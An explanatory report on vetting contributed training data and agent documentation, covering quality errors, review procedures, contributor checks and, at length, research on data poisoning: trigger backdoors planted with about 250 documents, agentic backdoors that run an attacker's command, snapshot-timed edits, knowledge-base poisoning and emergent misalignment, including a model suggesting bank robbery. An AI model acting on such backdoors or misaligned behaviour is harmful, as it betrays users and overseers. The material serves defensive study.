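# Vetting contributed training data and documentation for AI systems

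## What is contributed, and the three ways of checking it

AI systems learn from text written by people outside the developing team, and many also read such text while they work. A contribution is any item from an outsider that an AI system learns from or reads, such as a web page, a paid expert's model answer, a volunteer's rating or a software manual. Often the supplier doesn't know that an AI system will use it. Vetting means deciding which contributions to accept, and repairing the damage when a bad one gets through. Encyclopedias, scientific journals and open-source software projects faced the same task long before language models existed, and most of the vetting procedures come from them.

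### From a journal page to a chatbot

In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* published two papers set in columns. Decades later a scanning program read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron", producing "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase's later history. It appeared in two Iranian papers, published in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a separate translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

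The same researchers gave language models snippets of the original papers and looked at how each model continued them. GPT-2 and BERT, two early models, did not produce the phrase. OpenAI's GPT-3 produced it consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist commented on the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for discussing published papers. By then, GPT-3 had been in use for more than two years.

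Several people could have stopped the phrase. Whoever ran the scanner could have compared its output with the printed page, and the referees of the later papers could have questioned the term. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) divides the path after publication, which runs through software, into steps with different owners. A site owner decides what appears on a page and who may add to it. A crawler fetches the page, and an extraction program reduces it to plain text. The model developer then filters out pages that are too short, too repetitive, full of symbols or in the wrong language, and a small classifier scores the rest for quality. None of these filters tests whether a sentence is true, so they are unlikely to catch one nonsense term in otherwise ordinary scientific English.

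### Kinds of contribution

Web text is by far the largest kind of contributed material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were first trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar sources. Nobody can read that much, so any check has to be automatic or limited to a sample.

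Written demonstrations and preference labels come in far smaller amounts, usually from people the developer has recruited. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. People write ideal answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people compare several answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences and uses its scores as a reward.

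Models are not normally trained on test questions, but developers use the results to guide their work. If the answer key is wrong for some of the questions, a good model loses marks for answering those correctly, and scores stop being informative once the model's error rate comes close to the key's. Ettinger and colleagues had to allow for this when they chose which tests to rely on.

Texts about AI behaviour include research articles, essays, policies and fiction that describe how AI systems act or ought to act. Most reach a model as ordinary web text, though developers can also select them deliberately. They deserve separate attention because a model may learn from them to expect that systems like itself behave in certain ways. A careless text could then affect the model's own behaviour as well as misinform.

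Documentation for agents is the newest kind of contribution. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a command line. Agents can fetch documentation or instruction packages from public stores called registries. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, announced one called Context Hub in a letter, *Context for Coding Agents*, and explained why it is needed. He had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write code that calls a recent OpenAI model, and it used an older interface because its training data held far more examples of that one. An agent that fetches the current manual first can avoid this mistake, provided the manual is right. Other registries distribute "skills", packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counted 48,682 skills from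 17,130 authors on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, in March 2026, and 44.3% of the skills contained executable code.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and run-time reading

Contributions can reach a model through pretraining, fine-tuning and run-time reading. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and contributed demonstrations and preference labels are used at this stage. Run-time reading happens after training, when a system places a web page or a manual in the model's input for the task at hand without changing the model itself.

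Training adjusts billions of numerical weights a little at a time and leaves no separate record of each document in the model, so a developer who later finds a bad page cannot simply delete it from the model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the straightforward remedy as training the model again from scratch without the bad items, which is inefficient for large models. NIST also counts retraining from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, as a remedy. An error therefore takes more work to fix when more training came after it.

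Ettinger and colleagues published enough detail to estimate the cost of repairing a model. Their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which they price at $2.75 million. Pretraining in the broad sense took about 47 of those days, including roughly a day and a half of "midtraining" on selected high-quality data and a day of training on long documents. Fine-tuning and the related reinforcement learning took about nine. The repair estimates below assume a usable checkpoint from just before the bad item.

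| Where the bad item entered | What the developer runs again | Time on the Olmo 3 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | Everything | About 56 days |
| Start of midtraining | Midtraining, long-document training, fine-tuning | About 11.5 days |
| Start of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | About 9 days |
| A document read at run time | Nothing; the publisher corrects the document | No training time |

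At the same hourly price, nine days on the cluster cost roughly $440,000. Commercial developers train much larger models, at correspondingly higher cost. They are more likely to leave a minor error in place until the next model, or to try a cheaper method that weakens an item's influence but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

The bottom row of the table carries more risk than it appears to. Correcting a manual helps the next agent that fetches it, but doesn't fix code that earlier agents have already written from the faulty version. NIST also points out that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a fetched document can act as a command. A bad manual can affect a user within seconds, whereas the effect of a bad web page in pretraining has to survive filters and months of further training before it reaches anyone.

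### The three procedures

With an expert gate, a project accepts a contribution only after a qualified reviewer has approved it. Nupedia, the web encyclopedia that preceded Wikipedia, had one. A gate can keep a bad item out before anyone copies it or trains on it, but it takes reviewers' time, which limits how much a project can take in.

Open editing lets anyone publish or change material immediately and relies on others to correct it later. On Wikipedia, volunteers patrol recent changes. This method allows a high volume of contributions and fast updates, but each new error stays public until someone fixes it.

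After-the-fact correction means finding and removing bad material after someone has published, copied or trained on it. It can catch errors that no one could recognise earlier, but someone must then track down every copy and perhaps pay for retraining.

Few projects use only one procedure. Programmers call the options "review-then-commit" and "commit-then-review", where to commit is to enter a change in the shared code. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Different Development Modes*, a draft wiki page, describes a project that commits first and reviews later for most of the year, then requires review and consensus as a release approaches, when an error would soon do more harm. Even in the looser mode, only "committers", people to whom a project has granted the right, can change the code directly. The project therefore vets people before they can make changes and corrects their work afterward.

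Context Hub is closer to the expert gate. SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, which describes a proof-of-concept attack on the service, notes that contributors propose entries as pull requests, which someone must approve before they take effect. This approval step counts as an expert gate only if the approver knows the tool well enough to spot a false line in its manual.

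AI developers usually train on a snapshot of an openly edited encyclopedia, a copy taken on one date. Any error live on that date stays in the copy, even if an editor fixes the original within a few hours. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this by making an edit just before the snapshot is taken, so that it is copied before editors can revert it.

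### Careless and hostile contributions

A quality failure is wrong, careless or unsuitable material that someone supplied without intending to harm the model. The garbled microscopy phrase is an example, and so is much material written with other bad motives. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that profits from undermining confidence in medicine. Most of the industry's material is presumably aimed at human customers. A developer who scrapes it should treat it as unsuitable text to filter out, but the people who wrote it may not have thought about the filter at all.

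Poisoning is supplying material intended to change how a model behaves. The aim may be general, such as making a model favour one company's products or spoiling its answers on some subject. It may also be to create a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only in response to a particular phrase or pattern, called the trigger. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that such a model otherwise behaves normally, so a tester who never types the trigger sees nothing wrong. The access an attacker needs depends on the stage of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) observes that publishing on the open web can be enough to poison pretraining. Poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the developer's pipeline.

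Careless errors and hostile items need to be distinguished because a check that works well on one can fail on the other. Careless errors are scattered through a collection, so a random sample gives a fair idea of how many there are. Suppose a collection of one million items contains 20,000 careless errors and 100 hostile items. A reviewer who reads 1,000 items at random will come across about 20 errors, and nine times out of ten will come across no hostile items. Even if the sample includes a hostile item, the reviewer may not recognize it, because its author designed it to pass review. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the publicly released filtering tools and adjust the text until it gets through.

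Careless errors are not always independent, though. The microscopy phrase spread because authors copied it, and a badly written guideline can lead a hundred annotators into the same mistake. Items contributed in good faith can also be unsafe. The study of ClawHub examined flaws that well-meaning authors leave in their skills, such as an outdated software component, which an attacker can exploit through the agent that runs the skill.

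A contributor's intent can also be hard to classify. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024 about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. By April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as real. A few months is a short time for text to pass through pretraining, so the chatbots may well have found the preprints by searching the web at run time. The team planted the material to see what models would do with it, but, unlike an attacker, it filled the papers with jokes and a statement that the whole thing was made up. Any attentive reader would have rejected them. They got through because preprint servers publish without peer review and because no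 other source existed to contradict them. Ferentinos and colleagues call such a gap a data void and note that hostile groups look for them.

### The two mistakes of a check

Every check can accept a bad item or reject a good one. The preprint server made the first mistake with the bixonimania papers, which it took down only later. As an example of the second, Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter that deletes every page containing "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete their own article, which explains that the phrase is nonsense.

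A stricter check usually accepts fewer bad items but rejects more good ones, and the balance between these mistakes depends on how much bad material arrives. If a reviewer catches 80% of bad items and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, then out of 10,000 items, 1,000 of them bad, the reviewer rejects 800 bad items and 450 good ones. Of the 8,750 accepted items, 200 are bad, so the residual error rate (the share of accepted items that are wrong after checking) is 2.3%. If only 100 of the 10,000 items are bad, the residual error rate falls to 0.2%, but the reviewer rejects 495 good items and 80 bad ones, so 86% of the rejections are mistakes. A contributor to the second project would have good reason to call the review arbitrary, even though the reviewer catches bad items and wrongly rejects good ones at the same rates in both projects.

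A wrong rejection does more harm when there is less material to replace what was rejected. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of about six trillion tokens from about nine trillion tokens of cleaned text, so they could lose many good pages and still have enough. A registry, however, may hold only one manual for a given tool. If a reviewer wrongly rejects it, the agent has to rely on whatever it learned in training, which is the problem the manual was meant to solve.

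## How much harm a few bad contributions can do

How strict a check has to be depends on how much bad material a model can take in before it behaves badly. Some kinds of harm depend on the proportion of bad items in the collection, so halving the error rate helps even if thousands of errors remain. Others depend on the absolute number of bad items, and a few hundred may be too many however large the collection is.

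### The 250-document experiment

Researchers who studied poisoning in pretraining used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models trained on more data are harder to poison, because the attacker has to write and publish more hostile text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by planting a fixed number of documents in datasets of very different sizes.

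The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had recommended as the best use of computing power. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

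Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test for this, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, so random tokens score higher than fluent prose. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged.

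At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the result had depended on the documents' share of the training text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them for the same effect.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic plots the damage against the number of poisoned documents a model has been trained on so far, and the curves suggest why 100 were too few. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the damage stays flat until roughly 100 to 125 documents and then rises steeply. In the smallest model, it rises later, between about 150 and 250. A run with only 100 poisoned documents ends before the rise begins. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies somewhere between 100 and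 250, and 250 was the next value the team tried.

Random spot checks are already weak against rare hostile items, and here they are close to useless. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who reads 10,000 documents from the largest collection has roughly a 1% chance of seeing even one of the 250 hostile ones.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour in a different model. They resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. The team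 suspects this is because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In another, the team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after a trigger. With sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, mattered more than the amount of clean data. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate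 tested and 90 at the lowest.

The team also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with n for the size of the set and b for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

For any chosen success rate, the required b grows extremely slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the b needed for 80% success by about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit their data equally well, and the coefficients are rounded, so the equation is a better guide to the trend than to exact counts.

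### Harder behaviours and later training

The team tested a low-stakes behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger, partly because it can be measured without fine-tuning. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its safety training, and that nobody knows how far the pattern holds for larger models. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens are already more than 20 times the largest dataset in the experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

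The other large gap is that Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They did try a small imitation of it on the language-switching models, training them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on Pythia.

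*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that a backdoor planted in pretraining data survived later training on entirely clean data. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, before being trained as command-line agents. The backdoor was an instruction to run an attacker's command. When the trigger was text that occurs naturally on the target's machine, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in the agent's input, the figure was only 10.5%. In a test of this weaker trigger with just 2,500 poisoned documents, a single trained model responded on 1.4% of prompts.

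By the same proportions, the 0.1% dose was about 500,000 documents. A harder behaviour that has to persist through later training may therefore need far more than 250 documents. Every model in this experiment was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results cannot show whether the number needed would stay constant in a larger collection.

Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned about 90 of 4,500 examples (2%) in which a model refuses harmful requests. The model then complied with such requests more than 90% of the time when a trigger phrase was present. Later training on clean preference labels for harmless answers disabled the backdoor. Perhaps later training removes a backdoor when it exercises the same behaviour. Harmlessness labels bear directly on refusing harmful requests, and German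 questions with English answers bear directly on language switching. Ordinary command-line practice does nothing to correct a false rule about one particular command.

Standard tests give little warning that training data has been poisoned. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks on 12 open models that poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data. Eleven of the models produced the behavior the attacker wanted more than 70% of the time in their most vulnerable configuration, while scores on common benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point. The design of the poisoned examples affected the outcome more than the size of the model did.

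### Harm that grows with the share

A model's general quality declines in a different way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction of pretraining text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. For a poisoned share ε, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. The exponent decides what a reviewer gains by cleaning up. If a is 2, as the authors show it would normally be under smooth assumptions, cutting the bad share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. Their experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers, and in their simplified mathematical model a can fall below 1. With a at 0.5, cutting the bad share to a hundredth would still leave a tenth of the damage.

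Bad examples can also affect a model's behaviour on subjects they never mention. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, reports the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change.

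For each field, Wang and colleagues prepared one set of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong ones. The subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment, and reviewers are more likely to miss them. Wrong advice written in good faith could in principle do the same damage, because a contributor's intentions are not part of the training data. However, the worst results came from sets in which a model had been told to write thousands of wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had produced naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

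They also mixed correct and incorrect answers, and found that the degree of misalignment depended on the incorrect fraction. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's technical performance and safety had already dropped sharply when 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. Above 10% to 25%, they could deteriorate tenfold or more, and the model became unreliable throughout once fewer than half the examples were correct. In a set of 6,000 examples, 10% is 600 wrong answers, enough for a modest random sample to reveal the problem.

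These percentages may not transfer to other models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and in most cases stopping training earlier avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Reported rates also depend on the test questions, the model used as judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

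Researchers disagree about how easily a developer can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues report that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that apparently rapid recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A developer who relies on a small repair set should therefore check that it has changed more than the style of the replies.

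### When the count matters and when the share does

An experiment that varies the fraction of wrong answers in a set of fixed size also varies their number. To vary only the fraction, one has to keep the bad examples and add clean ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes such a test, with unrelated chat conversations as the clean data. Misalignment persisted, though it fell slightly in some cases. A contributor's wrong medical answers thus remain a problem even in a large set of unrelated material, and their share of the answers to similar questions probably matters more than their share of the whole set.

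This also suggests why triggers behave differently. Correct medical answers contradict wrong ones, so the balance between them affects what the model learns. But clean text normally doesn't contain an attacker's trigger, so adding more of it doesn't teach the model what should follow the trigger. The attack's success then depends mainly on how many times the trigger appears in the training data.

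Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones made for other users, answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

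According to Clarke and colleagues, when every example contains both the number task and the name, the data doesn't show which of the two the hidden trait goes with, and training tends to link it to the task. Adding clean lists without the name links the trait to the name instead. They found the same pattern with examples of cheating on tests, where adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. When a developer buys data, a trial run on one supplier's batch can therefore look harmless even though the same batch would create a backdoor in the full mixture.

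To decide how strict a check must be, a reviewer can start with the number of hostile items that can safely get through. In the pretraining experiment, 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, 10 examples were too few to reach the 80% mark, but 20 were enough. These figures come from simple behaviours in particular models, so they illustrate the calculation but are not safety limits.

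| Hostile items submitted | Share a check must stop if 100 may pass | Share a check must stop if 10 may pass |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 99.98% |

The table doesn't include the size of the collection. An attacker who expects a check to stop 98% of submissions can easily use software to make and send more copies. Careless contributors don't adapt in this way, and a check that stops 80% of their errors may be good enough for general quality in a collection of any size.

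Even one bad item can do harm if a system reads it at run time. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a system that looks up rules in a small knowledge base before it answers. One planted rule, 1.6% of the base, was retrieved for about 85% of test prompts. Retrieval depended on how well the rule matched the questions. Adding more planted rules had little further effect once they made up about 7.7% of the base, because they already filled most of the places in each lookup.

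### Who contaminates, and with what effect

Reports about contamination often treat three separate claims as one: that someone publishes material meant for AI systems, that chatbots repeat it after a web search, and that it has changed a trained model. The evidence for each is quite different.

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. According to Riddle Russia, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network publishes about three million articles a year and found that it has almost no human readers. The group concluded that the sites exist mainly to feed AI systems, which it called "LLM grooming". *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the people who coined the term, uses the more cautious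 phrase "potential intent". The lack of readers is circumstantial evidence of that intent, though it is hard to see another reason to publish so much.

The material also appears in more respectable sources. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from DFRLab, a research laboratory at the Atlantic Council, describes Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites. A developer who blocks those sites could still take in their claims through Wikipedia.

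Chatbots sometimes cite the network, but how often depends heavily on the questions. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticised that report for withholding its full list of questions and for including answers that flagged a claim as disinformation in its count. The paper's own test, in April 2025, put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that the network had covered and reputable outlets had not, the data voids described earlier. The test was small and the chatbots have since changed, but it suggests that chatbots cite the network mostly when their search tools find no better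 source.

All four chatbots could search the web, so their answers don't show that training on Pravda text altered a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examines training data and reports that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The laboratory couldn't test the articles' effect because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text only up to December 2023.

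It tested older material instead, giving the model the opening of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model completed one article almost word for word. That article came from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a different Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages. A group of pro-Chinese sites had left only empty pages in the archive, because their text loads through a script that the crawler doesn't run. A model therefore may not learn a site's text even if the site has been crawled. A model that can recite an RT article may also still answer a direct question about the article's subject correctly.

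DFRLab supports its warning with the 250-document result and adds that only a full retraining can repair a poisoned model. Both points go beyond what Souly and colleagues found. Their documents linked an artificial trigger to gibberish, whereas articles about Ukraine compete with much other writing on the same events, so their share of the coverage probably matters more than their number. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened their backdoors.

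Advertising also reaches training data. DFRLab found that Llama could supply the phone number and web address of companies that had paid for press releases, though this doesn't show that the model favored those companies. Advertisers can reach chatbots much faster through web search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking within a day. Despite the post's title, that speed suggests the ranking reached the chatbots through web search, as in the bixonimania case, rather than through training data.

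Other people contaminate data as a protest. Artists can use Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns wrong associations. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, targets AI companies' web crawlers. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) explains that the project asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately incorrect material, which crawlers then collect. According to Futurism, a source told the technology site The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. These reports establish the project's existence and aims but include no measurement of its effect on any model.

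The project aims to degrade models in general, which is difficult because that kind of harm grows with the share of bad text. To reach 0.1% of a collection the size of Olmo 3's, its pages would have to supply 5.9 billion tokens, or almost six million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and get them past the developer's filters. Far fewer documents could make up a large share of what a model learns about an obscure subject. DFRLab likewise expects the Pravda material to have more influence in languages other than English, because developers have less text in those languages to offset it.

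## Choosing contributors and measuring their work

Unlike developers who scrape the web, those who commission answers, ratings or labels can choose the contributors, test them before they start and compare their work as it arrives. Researchers designed most of the tests to catch guessing and carelessness, so someone who pastes in a chatbot's answers can pass nearly all of them.

### Staff, experts, vendors and volunteers

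Developers get human work from their employees, experts hired for a project, data vendors and volunteers. These categories overlap, since many experts now find such work through a vendor.

| Source | Cost | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | High, and salaries continue between projects | Well known, but limited to fields the company hires in | Direct: a manager can ask who did what | Low: material stays inside the company |
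| Paid experts | High per hour, but only while needed | Deep, if the credentials are genuine | A contract with a named person | Moderate: each expert sees the tasks |
| Data vendor | Wide range, plus the vendor's margin | Depends on the vendor's own checks | Indirect, sometimes through subcontractors | High: one vendor may hold several clients' material |
| Volunteers | Little or no pay, but much organising | Strong in rare languages and subjects, uneven elsewhere | Weak: people can leave at any time | High: the work is often public |

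Contributors' pay varies several-fold. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a 2023 Bloomberg report that contractors who reviewed answers from Google's Bard chatbot earned as little as $14 an hour. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country, for the ratings in Meta's Community Alignment Dataset. Professionals can earn more per hour than in their main job. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who writes training tasks for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. She earns as much from twenty hours a week at Mercor as from forty hours working with families.

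Data vendors now form a long, complex supply chain. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some vendors, such as Sama, employ their workers. Others, such as Scale AI's platform Outlier, pay independent contractors by the task, which rewards speed. When a contract passes through further subsidiaries, the company that trains the model may not know who did the work. Vendors can also go out of business. Sama, which once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating and blames lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). Clients who relied on Sama to keep track of who labelled each item may have trouble finding out.

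Volunteers have less reason to submit junk, because nobody pays them for it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes BigScience, a project in which over 1,000 people from 66 nations helped develop the language model BLOOM. Some joined to learn skills or publish research.

Aya, a project led by Cohere's research arm, asked volunteers to write training examples. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that about 3,000 people in 119 countries produced some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. Participants could write new examples, correct existing ones or rate other people's corrections, so the volunteers also did much of the checking. Few vendors could have found fluent writers in so many languages. However, according to the project's documentation, a few prolific contributors dominate the material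 in some languages. If only two or three volunteers speak a language, one person's habits can shape much of what a model learns about it from the dataset, and there may be nobody else to check the work.

### Identity and credentials

An identity check ties an account to a real person, and a credential check confirms that the person has the degree or licence they claim. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore relays an investigation by Inc. magazine into a project that reportedly lacked both. Scale AI ran the project, called Bulba Experts, to train Google's AI systems and meant to staff it with experts in the relevant fields. According to internal documents that Inc. obtained, contributors flooded it with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated reasoning.

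A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody verified the degrees. Many spammers still collected pay, and some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. The manager recalled that another department once assigned 800 spammers to the team. Various memos called for refusing or removing contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes every honest expert in those countries, and spammers can get around it with a VPN.

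Scale disputes the story. A spokesperson told Inc. that it was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" that removed spam before customers received anything. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the memos about spam show that Scale was at least looking for it. Determining how much spam reached Google would require measuring the error rate in the delivered items.

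Even a sound identity check establishes only who opened an account. The psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts by people buying and selling worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He concluded that many of the answers that look automated come from people abroad who speak little English and want the money.

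An interview can test what a candidate knows. Mercor had an AI agent interview Kozak on camera, and when she described a case she had handled, the agent asked for more detail about the parent. She received her first tasks two weeks later. Questions about a candidate's own cases are harder to prepare for than a request for a certificate, but they can't show that the same person will be doing the work a month later.

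### Tests with known answers

A qualification task is a test with known answers that people take before paid work begins. A gold question also has a known answer, but the developer mixes it into the ordinary work without marking it, so people can't save their effort for it.

Suppose a vendor asks ten yes-or-no questions and requires nine correct answers. For someone who gets each question right with probability p, the chance of passing is

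10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The first term is the chance of exactly one mistake, which can be on any of the ten questions, and the second is the chance of a perfect score. The table compares this rule with two more lenient ones.

| Who takes the test | 9 of 10 correct | 8 of 10 correct | 17 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who flips a coin | 1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| A worker who is right 90% of the time | 74% | 93% | 87% |
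| Someone who pastes from an AI that is right 95% of the time | 91% | 99% | 98% |

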